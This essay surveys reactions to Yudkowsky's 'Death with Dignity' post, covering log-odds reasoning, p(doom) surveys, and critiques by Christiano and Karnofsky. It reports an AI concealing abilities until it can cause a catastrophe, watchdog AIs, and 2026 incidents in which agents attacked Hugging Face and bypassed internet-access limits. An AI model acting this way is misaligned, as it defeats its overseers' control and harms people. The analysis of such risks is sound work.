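The first condition explains why a tiny gain now might matter. Ten doublings of the odds would raise humanity's chance of survival from 0.1% to about 51%, while nine would raise it to about 34%. The first doubling adds only 0.1 percentage points by itself, but it is worth nearly 17 if the other nine follow. The second condition matters just as much. If someone later found a way to add five percentage points whatever the odds beforehand, an early doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% would still be worth only 0.1 points at the end.

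Yudkowsky thought an emotional stance could help by making good long-term play rewarding day to day. People could pursue dignity until humanity was out of "the curve's basement", where the chance of survival barely responds to effort, and then aim at survival directly. One reader found this so clarifying that they thought it belonged in the post. Another commenter saw less of a problem, arguing that Yudkowsky could measure dignity in bits without trying to maximize the average number of bits, just as they measured their wealth in dollars without valuing each extra dollar equally.

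The original objector replied that anyone who expected repeated gains should already have raised their estimate. This follows from a rule of probability that Yudkowsky's readers would have known from *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, which explains that people can't expect evidence to shift their beliefs, on average, in a particular direction. Someone who puts survival at 0.1% but is sure the odds will double ten times should already say 51%. If they give that a one in ten chance, they should say at least 5%.

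This objection is a good argument against expecting the score to climb year after year, but Yudkowsky had not promised that it would. He expected a handful of projects to add a few bits while bad news made the situation worse. He also measured a project's bits by comparison with what would have happened without it. A forecast of 0.1% can already include all the work people are going to do, and without one of those projects it might have been 0.05%. The objector allowed that a more causal way of modeling the situation might avoid the problem, and accepted log-odds as a useful rule of thumb, comparing them to the rewards a game-playing program gets in training for clearing levels or collecting keys when the real aim is to win the game.

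The objection succeeds against log-odds as an ultimate goal, a position Yudkowsky did not defend. Readers of the post could easily miss this, because he explained the difference between the short and long term only in the comments.

### The comparison with maxipok

Other readers asked what the logarithm added to an existing rule, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "maxipok". The rule, which Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes in full, tells people pursuing the impartial good to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom had argued in an earlier paper, "Astronomical Waste", that for one kind of utilitarian, reducing existential risk should be priority "number one, two, three and four."

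For a single choice between known chances of survival, the two rules agree, because whatever raises the probability also raises the log-odds. They can disagree when someone averages log-odds over uncertain results. Under maxipok, the coin flip worth 0.55% is better than the sure 0.5%, and Yudkowsky would also choose the coin flip when trying to maximize the absolute probability. The rules also define success differently. Forethought's definition of existential catastrophe includes the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential, so humanity could survive in a condition that earns full dignity points and still fails maxipok.

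One commenter read the April post as maxipok plus three beliefs about the world. The first is that success is very unlikely by default. The second is that many plans, such as starting a third world war in the hope of a 2% chance of aligned AI, seem to offer a small but attractive chance only because their inventors have decided there must be a plan. The third is that no available plan would succeed alone, but many smaller steps would help a good plan if one turned up. For example, electing a president who understood the problem would not solve it, but that president might listen to a warning from a leading scientist. On this reading, Yudkowsky's practical advice comes from these beliefs, and someone could follow it without calculating log-odds.

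### Comfortable improbabilities

The advice against comfortable improbabilities is a case in point. The imaginary reader with the clever scheme defends it by an argument from expected utility. If A is the assumption that the scheme needs, then:

P(survival) = P(A) × P(survival if A) + P(not A) × P(survival if not A)

The reader assumes the second half of the sum is zero. If everybody dies whenever A is false, nothing people do in those worlds matters, and they may as well act as if A were true.

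The argument fails if there is even a slight chance of survival when A is false. Suppose A has a 10% chance of being true, and the scheme has a 5% chance of working if A is true and none otherwise. The scheme then gives a 0.5% chance of survival. Patient work that gave a 1% chance whether or not A was true would be twice as good. Yudkowsky expected any success from such work to come from unforeseen luck, and thought the particular miracle somebody had counted on was much less likely to happen.

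Making several assumptions is far worse than making one. If they are independent, their probabilities multiply:

| Chance that each assumption is true | One assumption | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| 30% | 30% | 9% | 2.7% | 0.24% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |

Each assumption with a one in ten chance of being true lowers the log-probability of survival by about 3.3 bits. Three of them lower it by about ten bits, as much as ten projects would add if each doubled a small chance of survival. Yudkowsky argued that even if it were sometimes right to stake everything on an unlikely assumption, a person could do so only once, and that in his experience people who reason this way don't keep count of their assumptions.

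Assumptions are often related, and multiplying their separate probabilities then understates the chance that they all hold. For example, three hopeful assumptions might all be true because alignment is easier than Yudkowsky thinks. If the first has a 10% chance of being true, and each of the others would be 50% likely if it were, all three hold with a probability of 2.5%, rather than the 0.1% in the table. A planner would need to work out how the assumptions are connected, and Yudkowsky thought desperate people took less care than that.

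To allow for unforeseen trouble, Yudkowsky would give perhaps a 50% chance in practice even to a scheme that seemed certain to him in theory. He compared alignment to rocket prototyping and computer security but did not say how often such plans had failed, so the figure shows little more than how distrustful he was.

One commenter made a better argument for giving extra attention to hopeful worlds. Effort raises the chance of survival most when that chance is near 50%, so people who might be too pessimistic should favor projects that would help if things are better than they think. Suppose someone gives a 90% probability to humanity's chance being 0.1%, and a 10% probability to its being 50%. A project that doubles the odds in either case adds about 1.8 percentage points on average, and 95% of that gain comes from the hopeful case. A person counting only bits would miss this difference, because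 the project adds one bit in both cases.

This person has kept the hopeful case at 10% and counted it once, so they are not indulging in a comfortable improbability. They also put overall survival at about 5%, so they don't really share Yudkowsky's forecast. Yudkowsky had used similar reasoning to decide when to work hardest. Christiano agreed that insisting the solution "has to be X" often dooms a plan at the start, and thought it better to prepare for good surprises in general. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish accepted the goal of maximizing log-odds for the sake of argument and objected only to the mindset.

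### Ethics when the odds are poor

If survival is all that matters and ordinary methods will fail, it can seem that people should try anything. One commenter argued that only outcomes matter, however hard people try, so people should break moral rules for even a one in 100,000 chance of success. They suggested halting the world's semiconductor supply, or having one researcher control an electrode in another's pleasure center to make that person work harder.

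Yudkowsky asked how likely such strategies were to work, or how likely the world was to survive after gaining three or six more years. The commenter admitted that the odds were low, and also admitted to being bad at judging probabilities below 1%. Yudkowsky summed up the plan as doing the bad thing and then almost certainly dying anyway. He asked the commenter to step back and not damage the reputations of people who were gathering resources and watching for a real opportunity.

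The possible harm is easy to underestimate. If humanity's chance of survival is 0.1%, a crime that adds one in 100,000 raises that chance by 1% of its value. The crime does more harm than good if the resulting scandal lowers everyone else's chance of success by more than that proportion. Another commenter argued that people who estimate such tiny gains are often wrong even about whether they are gains. The argument about scandal works only if the chance of survival is above zero, since a scandal could not reduce it otherwise. This is one reason it matters that Yudkowsky was speaking loosely when he wrote "0%".

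In the post, Yudkowsky traced the temptation to a mistake about what counts as a consequence. Asked about robbing a bank for the poor, some people immediately think of the robber's chance of being caught, the cost of insuring banks, the harm to trust, and what would happen if everyone did it. Yudkowsky thought these people could safely judge acts by their results. Others count only the money reaching the poor as a result, and treat everything else as an objection to judging by results at all. He told them to rely on moral intuition. He added that an effective altruist who says "I know not to rob banks" has missed the point, because the people he trusts would work out what was wrong with a new crime nobody had yet forbidden.

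This warning concerns the person doing the calculation as much as the act. It is sound advice for most people, but it is hard to challenge, because on this view anyone who thinks they have found a justified exception has given a reason to distrust their judgment. It does not rule out every desperate measure. When the same commenter asked about enhancing human intelligence, Yudkowsky doubted that there was time but favored starting anyway, since it seemed "a bit more dignified". Elsewhere in the comments, he wrote that he was more cheerful about long shots when their failure would not also destroy the worlds that still had hope.

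## The forecast, its critics and the question of deference

Yudkowsky meant his advice about dignity for people who already thought survival very unlikely. Most informed people who gave numerical estimates of the risk, including some of MIRI's researchers, were more hopeful than he was.

### What informed people thought the odds were

In 2021 Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He reported the results in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*. He had already posted the wording in *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* so that readers could guess the results. His second question was how likely it was that "the overall value of the future" would be "drastically less than it could have been" because of AI systems "not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended".

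Five people at MIRI answered, with 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. These figures include outcomes in which people survive but lose most of what the future might have held, so they are not probabilities of extinction. They exclude disasters in which an AI does exactly what its owners want. When Bensinger cited the answers in April 2022, he warned that the five might be much more pessimistic or optimistic than the rest of the staff, though he doubted that views at MIRI had changed much in the year since.

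The numbers were also rough. One of the 44 respondents spent about three minutes on the question, though they had thought about related ones before.

People elsewhere in the field were less worried. In August 2020, Clarke, ac and jonasschuett sent a survey to 135 safety and governance researchers, and 75 answered (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). One of the organizers gave the average estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI as 23% and the median as 10%. These figures were lower than Bensinger's, although the survey covered catastrophes from any use of AI, which should have made them higher. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one commenter suspected that Bensinger had heard from an unusual number of pessimists, or that something had pushed people's answers up. Bensinger had suggested that some respondents might have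 leaned towards his own high estimate because they knew about it.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, upvoted the April post but put the chance of success at about 30%. She wanted people to state their beliefs openly because it helps a community converge on the truth. Another commenter asked where her hope came from, arguing that some fool would eventually build a mind that became something like a god and did whatever it wanted. The commenter added that nobody knew how to make a mind want a particular thing, or what it ought to want. Kosoy answered that researchers might solve alignment in time, and that an aligned AI could then protect people from unaligned ones. She did not explain how this led her to 30%, but her figure was close to what three of the five people at MIRI had implied.

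### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered *AGI Ruin* on 19 June 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which listed 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He thought powerful AI had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, perhaps soon and without any warning that everyone accepted. He also thought many alignment projects avoided the main difficulties. In 2019 he had given humanity even odds of rising to such a challenge, and the response to COVID had made him less confident. But his estimate of the risk was far below Yudkowsky's. In an earlier interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he had used a figure of about 10% and noted that many people who worried about AI would put it higher.

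One of Christiano's main objections concerned trial and error. Yudkowsky argued that people must get alignment right on the first try that matters, because they will not survive a failure. Christiano agreed, but thought Yudkowsky often went from this to claiming that people can learn nothing from earlier failures. He said researchers could already study small-scale models of alignment going wrong. But he also thought companies could build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to solve it before they built something dangerous. In his view, this made the institutional problem vastly harder but affected the scientific one much less.

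Christiano also disputed the order of events. In Yudkowsky's stories, an AI often conceals its abilities until it can build nanotechnology and kill everyone. Christiano replied that companies train AI systems to do impressive things, and that this training selects against systems that hold back. He therefore expected weaker systems to do slightly less impressive work first. He also argued that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could greatly speed up alignment research too. Yudkowsky doubted that people could check such work. Christiano answered that in almost every field, checking a solution is much easier than finding one.

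Another objection bears on the April post, in which Yudkowsky gave MIRI's failure as one of his few reasons for despair. Christiano thought that MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve, and that society as a whole had put very little effort into alignment. He considered MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it, weak evidence that corrigibility was unworkable. He concluded that people mostly did not know how hard alignment was. This uncertainty is a good reason to reject near-certain doom, but it does not make an estimate of 10% any easier to defend.

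Some of Christiano's hope depended on having time. He put the chance of a "singularity", a runaway acceleration of technology, at about 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. One commenter thought that if Christiano raised the 2030 estimate to 50%, he should also expect less competent governments, less progress on alignment and a much higher risk of doom.

Yudkowsky replied to parts of this in the comments. Christiano had given roughly even odds that companies could compete by training AI to imitate human thought, which might be safer than rewarding it only for results. Yudkowsky answered that, taken far enough, such training produces a powerful optimizer that works out how to imitate people. Christiano said the question was whether this happened before or after AI surpassed human abilities, and that Yudkowsky had given little argument about the timing. He thought existing language models were weak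 evidence that it would happen late.

Christiano's reply was popular with people who had found Yudkowsky too confident. *Christiano on agreement/disagreement with Yudkowsky*, a post sharing the reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, said it expressed the poster's feelings better than anything else they had read, though it lacked Yudkowsky's "rhetorical oomph".

### Karnofsky on getting lucky

Christiano's case relied partly on researchers learning from experience. In *Success without dignity* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, imagined a future with little such learning, in which the groups working on AI risk stopped growing and had no surprising insights. He still thought humanity had more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover.

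His story begins with AI systems at roughly human level. He thought it plausible that aligning these would be easy, although it might also be "fiendishly hard". Systems that had learned from enormous amounts of human writing might already have a concept of doing what a supervisor hopes for, and a little more training might make them act on it. Companies could also train other AIs as watchdogs, or search hard for inputs that make a system misbehave, perhaps just to avoid lawsuits.

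If this worked, aligned systems might greatly outnumber misaligned ones. They could do alignment research, find security holes, or demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments would agree to strict monitoring. Karnofsky expected society to handle this badly, but he thought most successful human ventures look like "dumpster fires" from up close, and that a bednet full of holes may still prevent malaria.

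Karnofsky considered three common reasons for thinking his story hopeless: AI might surpass its supervisors too quickly, human-level ability might bring dangerous ambitions with it, and a few misaligned systems might cause a catastrophe even if aligned ones outnumbered them. He thought each was plausible but less than 50% likely. Someone can find each argument unconvincing and still be very worried, because together they could make disaster the most likely outcome. If each had a 40% chance of being true, independently of the others, there would be about a 22% chance that all three were false, which is more than Karnofsky's 10%.

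Karnofsky thought the burden of proof lay with people who were sure of doom, because an AI takeover is a fairly specific event. Soares had already argued the reverse. He put the chance of ruin within people's lifetimes above 90% because he thought most possible outcomes were ruinous and the safe ones were few and hard to reach. In the comments on *Success without dignity*, one reader took a position between them. The reader wrote that people who introduce revolutionary technologies have rarely shown much foresight about the consequences, citing social media and processed food. The reader concluded that a good outcome would require a radical change for the better, which luck alone seemed unlikely to bring, but agreed that probably nobody knew enough about alignment to be highly confident either way.

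One of Karnofsky's reasons for hope has weakened. In 2023 the most capable models learned mostly by predicting text, with only a little reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its results. This gave him hope because the models had few chances to gain from deceiving people, though he guessed that it would change. By 2026 reinforcement learning was such a large part of training that companies that were worried about their models paused it specifically.

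### The case for policy

Other readers thought the forecast ignored the possibility that governments might stop companies from building AGI, even if nobody could align it. One commenter wrote in April 2022 that Yudkowsky gave alignment a 0% chance, but that policy had better than even odds if people seriously tried it. At the time, only the big technology companies could make money from serious work on AI capabilities. They were few and easy to inspect, and they had a lot to lose by breaking the law.

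The same commenter thought LessWrong could reach people in power, because influential writers read bloggers who read the forum. But the commenter thought those bloggers could not pass on an argument that rested on Yudkowsky's intuition, and that an agreement with China would also have to wait until prominent people believed in the danger.

Others replied that lawmakers would struggle to define AGI research, that companies would look for ways around any definition, and that governments might want to build AGI first and would resist the intrusive inspections needed to check on one another. One pointed to the American moratorium on "gain of function" research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Officials had decided that a leading scientist's work did not count as gain of function and had kept funding it. Yudkowsky suggested that the optimists get that research banned first "and then move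 on to much harder problems like AGI".

A defender of policy replied that the comparison with biological research was unfair, because an old and stubborn bureaucracy controlled that field and nothing like it existed for AI. The defender argued that if an AGI project cost more than a billion dollars, perhaps fewer than twenty companies could attempt one, and each would want to catch its rivals cheating. A skeptic still wanted to see a ban precise enough to be a law, but conceded that limits on computing power would be easier to enforce than rules about which programs were dangerous.

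Christiano also thought Yudkowsky had underrated ordinary politics. Yudkowsky hoped someone would use an aligned AI for a "pivotal act", a single step that would stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Christiano thought other governments would rightly see a company with that much power as a threat to their existence. He thought persuading governments to restrict AI would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gave it much better odds than Yudkowsky gave humanity's survival overall. A commenter on his reply noted that governments' early responses to COVID ranged from highly incompetent to quite competent, so failure was not inevitable. Another answered that AI would be much harder to deal with, since a virus can't think and governments had dealt with similar viruses before.

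The commenters who favored policy never justified their "better than even" odds. But by the time of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI had come to agree with them that it should put its effort into policy.

### Whom to believe

In April 2022 most readers could not check the forecast, because Yudkowsky's full list of reasons did not come out until June. A few had read a private draft of the list. One said they would have given up several months of their life to see it, and strongly upvoted the April post largely because of that draft. The same reader found the post "so opaque and confusing" that they were unsure whether it did more good than harm.

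Another commenter adopted Yudkowsky and MIRI's forecast because their reasoning had seemed very good whenever the commenter could examine it. People have to rely on others like this all the time, but someone can reason well on many subjects and still be badly wrong about the future of AI. MIRI's staff had also given differing answers, so there was no single MIRI view to adopt.

Bensinger discouraged this sort of trust. When a reader stressed that conversations with dozens of people had informed the April post, Bensinger replied that Yudkowsky was "still some guy who can be wrong about things". He thought founders of a young field could go wrong more easily than authorities in an established science. He also pointed out that most people working full time on alignment had a far lower p(doom) than Yudkowsky.

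Yudkowsky did not ask readers to defer to him. In Q6 he pointed those who wanted to be told what to believe towards the more hopeful experts. This is kind to frightened readers but a poor way to estimate a risk. Someone who cannot judge the arguments would do better to count the gloomy experts too. The surveys and replies would then suggest a serious risk of catastrophe, but not near-certainty.

Deferring to the average opinion among researchers is not simple, because that average depends a good deal on which groups have hired the most people. People at MIRI and in agent foundations tend to share Yudkowsky's way of thinking about the problem, while most safety researchers at AI companies are closer to Christiano's.

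Not everyone who disagreed had said so publicly. One researcher had privately listed their objections to *AGI Ruin* and published them only after Christiano's reply appeared. The two lists shared eleven points. "Why privately?!" Yudkowsky asked, and wondered whether people were afraid to disagree with him until Christiano did. Another commenter told him that many readers took him to mean that "they should just shut up because they're not you", even if they thought they had a solution. If many people held back their disagreement, the forum would have looked more united behind the forecast than it was.

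Another respondent to Yudkowsky's question said *AGI Ruin* had made them more hopeful, because they had expected worse and found no new kind of obstacle in it. Their main argument was that people reliably come to care about things in the real world, such as dogs and their families, so at least one process can produce minds that do. A critic replied that alignment also requires somebody to choose what a mind cares about, and that human development doesn't show how to do this. After a short exchange, the two largely agreed on this distinction. They could have that exchange only because Yudkowsky had published his reasons.

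*AGI Ruin* did not settle the question of deference. A researcher who had debated Yudkowsky recalled him saying many times that his ideas were hard to explain. The researcher thought that anyone who understood the ideas well enough to be so confident would find them easier to explain. Karnofsky could imagine becoming about 70% confident in Soares's view after much more thought. But he doubted that most people were in a position to be certain of danger, or should rely on Soares's or Yudkowsky's certainty.

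Yitz, a LessWrong user who was still working through Yudkowsky's claims, started a separate thread asking to be convinced. Yitz's brother had dismissed the danger because he saw Yudkowsky as an alarmist. Like the commenter who trusted MIRI, he judged the forecast by who made it. Asking for the arguments, as Yitz did, was better for anyone with the time to follow them.

### Three predictions and the record to late 2026

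Nobody can yet say whether the main forecast was right. But Yudkowsky also predicted how people would behave in the meantime, and by October 2026 there was some evidence about that.

He expected managers to override warnings from inside their own laboratories. In July 2026 OpenAI found that a swarm of its agents had probably attacked the AI model host Hugging Face. It paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). In September an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and paused most other work in which its most capable models used tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its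 authorized limits (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

Unlike the managers in Yudkowsky's scene, these managers did stop, but they had much clearer warnings. His saw only an uncertain hint of what a system might be planning. OpenAI's August pauses were also brief. On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its own safety rules. Anthropic had meanwhile weakened its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Yudkowsky's imaginary managers also carried on partly because rivals were close behind.

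Yudkowsky's prediction that nobody would listen looks worse. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Both then briefed the UN Security Council. Governments have been slower to act. President Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, as Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). Later that month he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Yudkowsky had written that nobody would listen "in the end", so he could still be right if the warnings change little.

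He also expected that if some laboratories held back, another, such as Facebook's, would go ahead. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook's parent company, Meta, implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down. But ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he also said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Other companies kept going while OpenAI held back. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's September pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the following week, though it restricted access at first. Some restraint spread, since Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. No leading laboratory has yet stopped long enough to show whether its rivals would stop too.

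## What readers did: despair, leaving, coping and renewed effort

Readers who at least half believed the forecast responded in different ways. Some were distressed. Some gave up work on alignment, worked less hard or left the community. Others found ways to cope and carried on much as before, and a few started working on alignment or decided to do more. Some people responded in several of these ways.

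Most of the evidence is comments written on forums, often within days of reading the post. They are a good record of how readers felt at the time, but not of what readers did next.

### Distress

One reader said the post had made them cry. They were replying to the commenter who had asked how LessWrong's users could help with MIRI's new strategy, and they suggested guidance on mental health. They guessed that the prospect of doom hurt between 10% and 40% of AI researchers "pretty badly", and that better guidance would make those researchers more productive and less likely to burn out. But they admitted to knowing little about researchers' states of mind, and suspected that good guidance would be too hard to work out to deserve many resources.

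Another commenter reminded readers, and mostly themselves, that people can face reality without making themselves miserable. Someone replied that they could not, wrote that "The anime protagonist just told everyone that there's no hope," and said they were going drinking. A third person answered that feeling awful might then be the best they could do, but that drinking until the end of the world probably was not, and referred them to Yudkowsky's answer about giving up. The joke about the protagonist suggests that the post upset this reader partly because Yudkowsky wrote it. The post contained few new arguments, but the reader had apparently been counting on him to have some hope left.

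Some readers were already afraid before "Death with Dignity" appeared. On 13 April 2022 the LessWrong user Ruby published a short post of advice, *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom*. One person who commented on it had been seriously worried since 2018, after hearing Yudkowsky on a podcast. MIRI's post "revived these old fears" without telling them of any danger they didn't already know about. The commenter took comfort in thinking of all the people in past plagues, wars and famines who had expected to lose everything that mattered to them, because it made the commenter feel less alone.

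The post made a few readers feel better. One was calmer and thought it was "nice to be frank". Another sent it to their elderly father, who did not know why anyone worried about AGI. The father replied that no one gets out alive and that his child should pray, and the reader somehow found this helpful.

The comments probably leave out some of the worst distress, because Yudkowsky had told readers to have their breakdowns in private or with a trusted friend.

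### Withdrawal

It is hard to find anyone who left alignment research and publicly cited the April post or MIRI's pessimism as the reason. Several cases are similar, but each differs in some important way.

Yudkowsky himself is the best-documented case of someone in the field easing off. But the post did not cause this, since he reported in it that he had already slowed down.

One commenter called the post "severely demotivating" and said that if an out-of-control AI was about to destroy everyone, they might "go full hedonist" and stop putting work into anything. They did not say that they worked on alignment or had stopped doing anything. Another reader accepted much of Yudkowsky's pessimism and said that, having no promising ideas about AGI, "I only cultivate my garden." Somebody asked whether they had considered an introductory course or career advice. The reader had not, because they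 had no ideas in the field and a low opinion of much of the work in it. This reader did not work in alignment, but the field may have lost a possible recruit.

The clearest announcement of a departure was a reader's comment on a pair of February 2023 essays about coping. The reader craved ignorance and envied their wife, who as far as they knew had never heard that anyone held such beliefs. They resented AI researchers, the culture of LessWrong and especially "certain MIRI founders and their declarations of defeat", a phrase that comes close to naming the April post. They thought they needed to cut themselves off from LessWrong altogether, and suggested that anyone who was not going to solve alignment consider doing the same. They were leaving a forum rather than a research job, and planned to stay for a while to see the replies.

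A memoir by a member of London's effective altruism community describes someone who did leave research. In 2021 a doctoral student in machine learning told the writer that he expected AI to kill him. Everyone in his lab regarded the danger as science fiction, which made him feel lonely and "a bit crazy". A year later he had quit the doctorate and felt much better, though he still thought AI would probably kill him. The writer warns that these stories come from an unreliable memory. The memoir does not connect his decision with Yudkowsky or MIRI, and he had been miserable long before April 2022. His case suggests that people can feel much better by changing their surroundings, even if they don't become more hopeful.

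The lack of a clear case is only weak evidence that nobody left. Someone who gives up on a field may not want former colleagues to know, and has little reason to go back to its forum and explain why, while someone who wants to join has a reason to post because they need advice.

### New and greater commitment

Several readers did post for that reason. One wrote that the April post had "finally convinced me to try to solve alignment". This reader had also been reading a report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows. They thought the problem might be important but could make little sense of the plan for using a solution, in which AI systems would repeatedly delegate work. Together, the post and the report persuaded them that nobody knew what to do and that they could not just wait for experts to save the world.

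This reader set aside four days, from the 14th to the 17th of the month, to see whether they could make any progress. They meant to start by looking for a formal way to express human values, then work out how an AI might use it to judge possible futures. They expected alignment to remain a hobby because they lived in Europe and thought there were no suitable organizations there. Another commenter encouraged them not to give up after only four days and suggested that, if the research came to nothing, they could help teach an introductory course, contribute to a wiki or host dinners for two or three interested people. The reader did not report back in that discussion, so it is not known whether they carried out the plan.

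Others said the post had affected them in the same way. One had decided to "somewhat radically re-orient my life" but gave no details. Another could no longer leave the problem to the experts and thought newcomers might find angles that nobody had tried. This person was also rather happy, imagining that they might live to see a utopia and even help bring it about. They evidently took the post as a call to work but did not accept its forecast.

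One reader's career plans depended on whether Yudkowsky meant his "0%" literally. The reader had a well-paid job but thought looking for a way to prevent the catastrophe might be more worthwhile. If the chance of success really was zero, they would "probably go into art".

The person who had asked how to help with MIRI's new strategy described themselves as outgoing and a skilled amateur programmer. A commenter tested them by asking for five or six ways a conference on AI safety might do more harm than good. They came up with seven, including a bus crash that would kill several important researchers. The commenter was impressed and suggested they look into building the movement, which would mean organizing events and bringing in new people.

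Deciding to help was harder for people who could not judge the arguments. A layperson commenting on *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* had followed the community for a long time and could explain some of its technical problems, but still couldn't tell which experts to trust. They got the impression from the forum that they should quit their job, take out loans and rush through an advanced degree in machine learning, and they had no way to check whether this was good advice.

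Almost everyone who answered thought it was not. They pointed out that grants could pay for study or a trial period, so nobody needed to borrow money, and that the field also needed software engineers, organizers and people who worked on policy. One warned that the apparent opinion of most LessWrong users was not enough evidence for such a large decision. Another thought Yudkowsky was far more pessimistic than most people who knew the subject. Someone else recommended quitting the job anyway and enjoying the sunshine.

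The discussion gave practical help to at least one other person, who wanted to contribute but had to cover rent and food. Commenters directed them to 80,000 Hours, a careers organization for people who want to do good, and told them that grant applications were less daunting than they sounded. The person hadn't known that 80,000 Hours advised individuals, and said they planned to ask it for help. This was only a stated intention, and a rise in applications for grants, courses and jobs compared with earlier months would be much better evidence that the post brought people into the field.

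### The other news of that April

Many readers would have been alarmed that month even if Yudkowsky had posted nothing. Ruby attributed the alarm to both the April post and the very impressive results that several AI laboratories had published, all in the two weeks before his guide. Three years later, in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, he named two of these results, Google's large language model PaLM and OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. He also reported that people were deciding to enter alignment and that many more posts about AI were appearing on LessWrong.

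New evidence, apparently the laboratories' results, persuaded one commenter to act when Yudkowsky had not. At first they argued with his forecast, calling their comment an expression of the "Bargaining stage of grief". They accepted that alignment was hard but did not see why it would remain nearly hopeless if a hundred times as many people worked on it. They later said that the past week's evidence had persuaded them that AGI was most likely five to fifteen years away. They now wanted "mass within-elite advocacy" and soon published a post urging the leaders of effective altruism to raise the alarm.

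It is just as hard to separate the causes of one person's distress. The London memoir describes how, by February 2023, its writer woke most mornings with a vague sense of doom. He could think of many possible reasons: his beliefs about alignment, OpenAI's rapid progress, reading post after post about p(doom), the dark winter, a general tendency to anxiety, and not having secured funding for his own job. Four months later he was still frightened but was hosting an event on AI governance for about 70 people, so he would have been hard to place in a survey that sorted people into the distressed and the committed.

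A reader of *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* described months of panic attacks that began in 2024, when illness and news about AI made their own death and humanity's feel real for the first time. If the attacks had started in April 2022, someone would probably have attributed them to "Death with Dignity".

The 2020 and 2021 surveys covered researchers' views on the risk from AI, not their morale. No comparable survey of morale seems to exist for these months, so the closest available figure is the guess of 10% to 40%, and the person who made it had little evidence for it.

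A proper before-and-after comparison would have had to begin in March 2022, before anyone knew it would be useful. Surveyors would have needed a list of people that did not depend on who chose to comment, such as all staff of alignment organizations and everyone enrolled in an introductory course. They would have asked these people standard questions about anxiety and depression, along with how many hours they worked and whether they planned to stay in the field, and repeated the questions in April and again a year later. They would also have had to find out what happened to those who stopped replying, since people who had left in despair would probably be among them.

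Even such a survey would not have established the post's effect, because people who read it probably differed from those who did not, perhaps because they were already more worried or more attached to Yudkowsky. PaLM and DALL-E 2 were also announced so soon after the post that surveyors would have needed answers from the first few days of April to separate its effect from theirs.

### Advice for the first few weeks

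In *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom*, Ruby mostly advised readers to slow down. He told them to work out their own expectations instead of absorbing everyone else's alarm, and to find a way of living with those expectations that suited them and kept them in touch with reality. They should be gentle with themselves if this took months. He saw no need for rash action, because even the people who expected AGI soonest spoke of years, not weeks. He also thought it was all right if some readers weren't yet in a position to contribute.

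Ruby's last piece of advice was to beware of the "unilateralist's curse". When many people can each take a step that affects everybody, whoever is most optimistic about it may go ahead even though most of the others think it would do harm. Ruby had noticed several proposals for political action on LessWrong. He thought such action might well be justified, but it is often impossible to undo, and he asked people to consult others first. He wrote that if nobody had tried a plan yet, the likely reason was that it was risky, not that nobody had thought of it.

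Ruby said in a footnote that he was inclined to agree with Yudkowsky. He also stressed that people in the field disagreed about p(doom), and that readers should think it through for themselves even if there were a consensus. One commenter found this hard to do. They saw good arguments for the danger and could not refute them, but suspected that the right blogs could have put them in the same position about climate change, hyperinflation or animal suffering, so they did not trust their own sense of being persuaded.

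People kept reading the guide well after that fortnight. Later in April, a writer linked to it in reflections on 101 conversations at an effective altruism conference. MATS, a training program for alignment researchers, was still linking to it in job advertisements in October 2024.

### Carrying on

Some readers needed little advice because they were already pessimistic. Bensinger, who had explained the post on MIRI's behalf, wrote that he had been very pessimistic when he entered the field and that "a little additional doominess" would not make him give up. He saw himself as working to win. Another commenter said that dropping the belief that everything would work out was like feeling their feet on the ground again. They found life more joyful that way and thought they were more creative. Someone replied that this did not match their own experience.

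In the London memoir, an alignment researcher says in the summer of 2022 that nobody at his workplace pays more than the minimum into a pension, because they all doubt they will need one. He was still cheerful about his research. "We're not super hopeful, but we're trying," he said. The story is secondhand, but it is one of the few about what people did. The researchers kept working while giving up money they would badly miss if the forecast was wrong.

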